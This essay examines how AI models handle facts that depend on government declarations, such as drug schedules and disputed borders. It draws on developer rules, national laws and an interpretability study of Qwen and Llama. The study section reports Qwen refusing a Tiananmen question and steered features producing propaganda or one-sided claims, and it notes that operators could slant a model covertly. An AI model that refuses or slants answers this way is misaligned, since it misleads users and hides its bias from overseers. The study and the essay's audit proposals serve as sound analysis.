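The Model Spec's guidance on dates is already close to what is needed for declared facts. Under the spec, a model asked for the population of Paraguay should search the web and give the figure with its date. OpenAI marks an answer from the 2022 census as a violation because the information is probably out of date.

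The rule on objectivity helps less. Under it, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions, and on moral questions it should generally give the relevant context without taking a stance. The status of Kashmir fits neither description, and no experiment can show which schedule a drug is in. None of the rules on assumptions, uncertainty and objectivity mentions facts that depend on whose declaration counts.

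They come from the edition of 27 October 2025. OpenAI revised the document that December and again in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The August revision clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for questions like "When did Congress rename the Defense Department?", which assumes a law that Congress hasn't passed.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) allows Claude to explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot can predict anything, because the context makes the framework clear. Such an explanation is a detached statement. The same reasoning applies well to declared facts, and would let Claude call gabapentin a Class C drug in a conversation about British pharmacies. But the passage doesn't explain which framework to choose when the context leaves it open. Elsewhere, Anthropic tells Claude not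 to create false impressions through technically true statements, which would rule out answering the traveller with just "no".

The same document has an exercise that could help a developer choose a default. For requests that might be harmful, Anthropic tells Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the reply that is best for the whole group.

Suppose 1,000 people in Michigan ask only whether gabapentin is controlled, and that 980 of them want the local rule while 20 are about to travel. A plain "no" would mislead the 20 travelers, and asking everyone about their plans would inconvenience the other 980. Answering "Not in Michigan or under US federal law, but some states and countries control it" would warn the travelers and serve everyone else almost as well as a plain "no".

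### What states require

Some governments restrict what a model may tell its users, so a provider can't always use the default it thinks best.

China's interim measures on generative AI have applied since 15 August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites separatism or undermines national unity. They also require providers to improve the accuracy and reliability of their models' output. These duties can conflict, because an accurate answer about Taiwan has to include the Taipei government's position, and the measures don't specify whether reporting it counts as undermining unity. A cautious company will therefore have its model refuse to answer or repeat Beijing's position.

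The measures don't apply to a company that offers its model only abroad. But if a company trains one model for both domestic and foreign markets, the model may behave the same way in both. This could help explain why Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 failed every question in Ko's test in English as well as in Chinese.

India's law is narrower and treats maps more strictly than words. Under the Criminal Law Amendment Act of 1961, as later amended, anyone who publishes a map of India that doesn't match the official Survey of India maps risks up to six months in prison, a fine or both. Questioning India's frontiers in words is an offence only if it is likely to harm the country's safety or security. There is therefore good reason for a chatbot in India to use the official border when it draws a map, while a sentence that attributes each claim to its government carries less risk. The difference makes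 some practical sense, because anyone drawing a map usually has to choose one line, even where a sentence could describe two.

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets two principles for language models that US federal agencies buy. Models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They should also be politically neutral, and developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts. Companies may still sell the public models that don't follow them.

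The order doesn't explain what neutrality means when two governments have declared different things. A federal form requires "Gulf of America", but using only that name in a briefing for Mexican officials would take a side. The order also gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, so critics can reasonably object that its definition of neutrality is political.

A legal duty gives a provider a reason to limit an answer, but it is not evidence that the limited answer is complete. OpenAI's Model Spec sensibly requires that, if local law forces the model to leave something out, the reply tell the user what type of information is missing and why. The reply must also identify anything the law forced the model to add. Under that rule, a map service in India could show the official border with a note that Indian law requires it.

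### Locating a political alignment inside a model

Users can't easily check whether a company follows such a rule, because a model's political leaning may come from its training and not appear in its instructions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) showed that researchers with access to a model's internals can sometimes find such a leaning and change it.

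Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B from the American company Meta and Qwen3 8B from the Chinese company Alibaba. They ran the same text through both and trained a program called a crosscoder on the models' internal activity. The program learns a large set of "features", patterns that can be combined to approximately rebuild the activity. An ordinary crosscoder tends to find features that both models share, so the researchers reserved some features for each model and prevented the program from using them to rebuild the other model's activity.

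One of Qwen's reserved features corresponded to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without intervention, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model produced text resembling propaganda, and when they weakened it, the answer became more truthful. Narrower features concerned Taiwan's sovereignty and Hong Kong's political status. Strengthening these made Qwen state Beijing's position in response to a generic prompt.

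Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim that America is superior, while weakening it had no interpretable effect.

The researchers then varied the strength of the two main features across 30 prompts and had another model, Claude Opus 4.1, rate the answers. Each feature had a strong effect on its own model and almost none on the other. This is good evidence that the features influence political answers instead of merely accompanying them.

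The method is less reliable at finding features. In five training runs, the broad Chinese feature appeared every time, the American one four times and the narrower Chinese ones two or three times. Most of the features the program assigned to a single model had no meaningful effect on behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar Communist Party feature in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B, so the finding is only weak evidence about Chinese models in general.

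They make no claim about where the features came from. Qwen's could have come from Chinese regulation or from a large amount of Chinese state media in the training data.

Weakening a political feature would not by itself make a model accurate about declared facts. A less partisan model may still not know which governments recognise Taipei, and the 30-prompt test rated political alignment and coherence, not factual accuracy. The intervention is also imprecise, since strengthening the features made the models bring up the Chinese Communist Party or American exceptionalism even when the prompts were about other countries.

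The method would most obviously be useful to auditors, who could look for such features before a government or company adopts a model. But anyone who runs the model could also use the method to strengthen a feature, and users would see only the altered answers.

### Objections to naming the authority

Critics might say that naming an authority and a date in every answer would make chatbots tiresome and that people would stop reading the qualifications. Developers' rules give this objection some support. Anthropic warns Claude against "excessive caveats", and OpenAI ranks a confident right answer above a hedged one.

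Adding "in the UK, since April 2019" makes a claim more specific and easier to check, whereas a hedge such as "it may be controlled" weakens it. The answer to the traveller above is confident, and she can act on it.

The critics are right that an answer doesn't need to name the authority when only one is plausible. Someone who asks who the president of France is doesn't need to hear about the French constitution. A workable approach is to name the authority if some of the people likely to ask the question live under a different rule, and to give the date if the fact changed recently or could change soon. For most everyday questions, this would add no more than a short phrase to the answer.

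A list of positions can also make a weak claim look as strong as its rival, as when a model writes only that "Russia says one thing about Crimea and Ukraine says another." The remedy, as in scoring models' answers about Crimea, is to include the facts that distinguish the claims. For example, the model could add that in March 2014, 100 states voted for the UN General Assembly's resolution affirming Ukraine's territorial integrity, 11 voted against and 58 abstained, so that readers don't think the world is evenly split.

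OpenAI's rule on objectivity supports the same conclusion, since under it the model should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. For declared facts, though, acceptance and evidence can favour different answers. Far more governments recognise Beijing than Taipei, but Taipei governs Taiwan. A model should report recognition and control separately, because combining them into a single weight would hide the most useful part of the answer.

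Some claims don't belong on the list, such as a man's declaration that his garden is an independent country when no state recognises it and his local council still collects his taxes.

The most serious objection to having a model defer to authorities is that it will present whatever they declare as true, so a government could change its answers by issuing a decree.

The right answer to a question about a declared fact should depend partly on what those in power have declared. When Utah put gabapentin on its schedule of controlled substances, the right answer to whether it is a controlled substance in Utah changed. After a coup, a resident who asks whether there is a curfew tonight needs to know about the new rulers' order. A model that left it out because they seized power illegally could get the resident arrested. The model can report the order, name who issued it and add that other governments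 don't recognise them.

AI systems should defer to an authority only on what it has the power to declare. An official statement is only part of the evidence on whether people are going hungry or whether a drug is safe, as the Vioxx case showed.

Naming the authority also gives the user some protection against one-sided answers. Someone who reads "India claims all of Kashmir" is more likely to ask who disagrees than someone who reads "Kashmir is part of India." The protection is incomplete, because a company could have its model attribute every claim correctly and still mention only one government's claims.

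OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it has promised not to use system messages, the hidden instructions it adds to a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. The promise is valuable, but instructions are only one way to slant a model, as the experiments on Qwen and Llama show. Outsiders can test for slant without seeing the instructions or the model's internals by asking the model about each government's position in several languages, as in the test proposed for Crimea.
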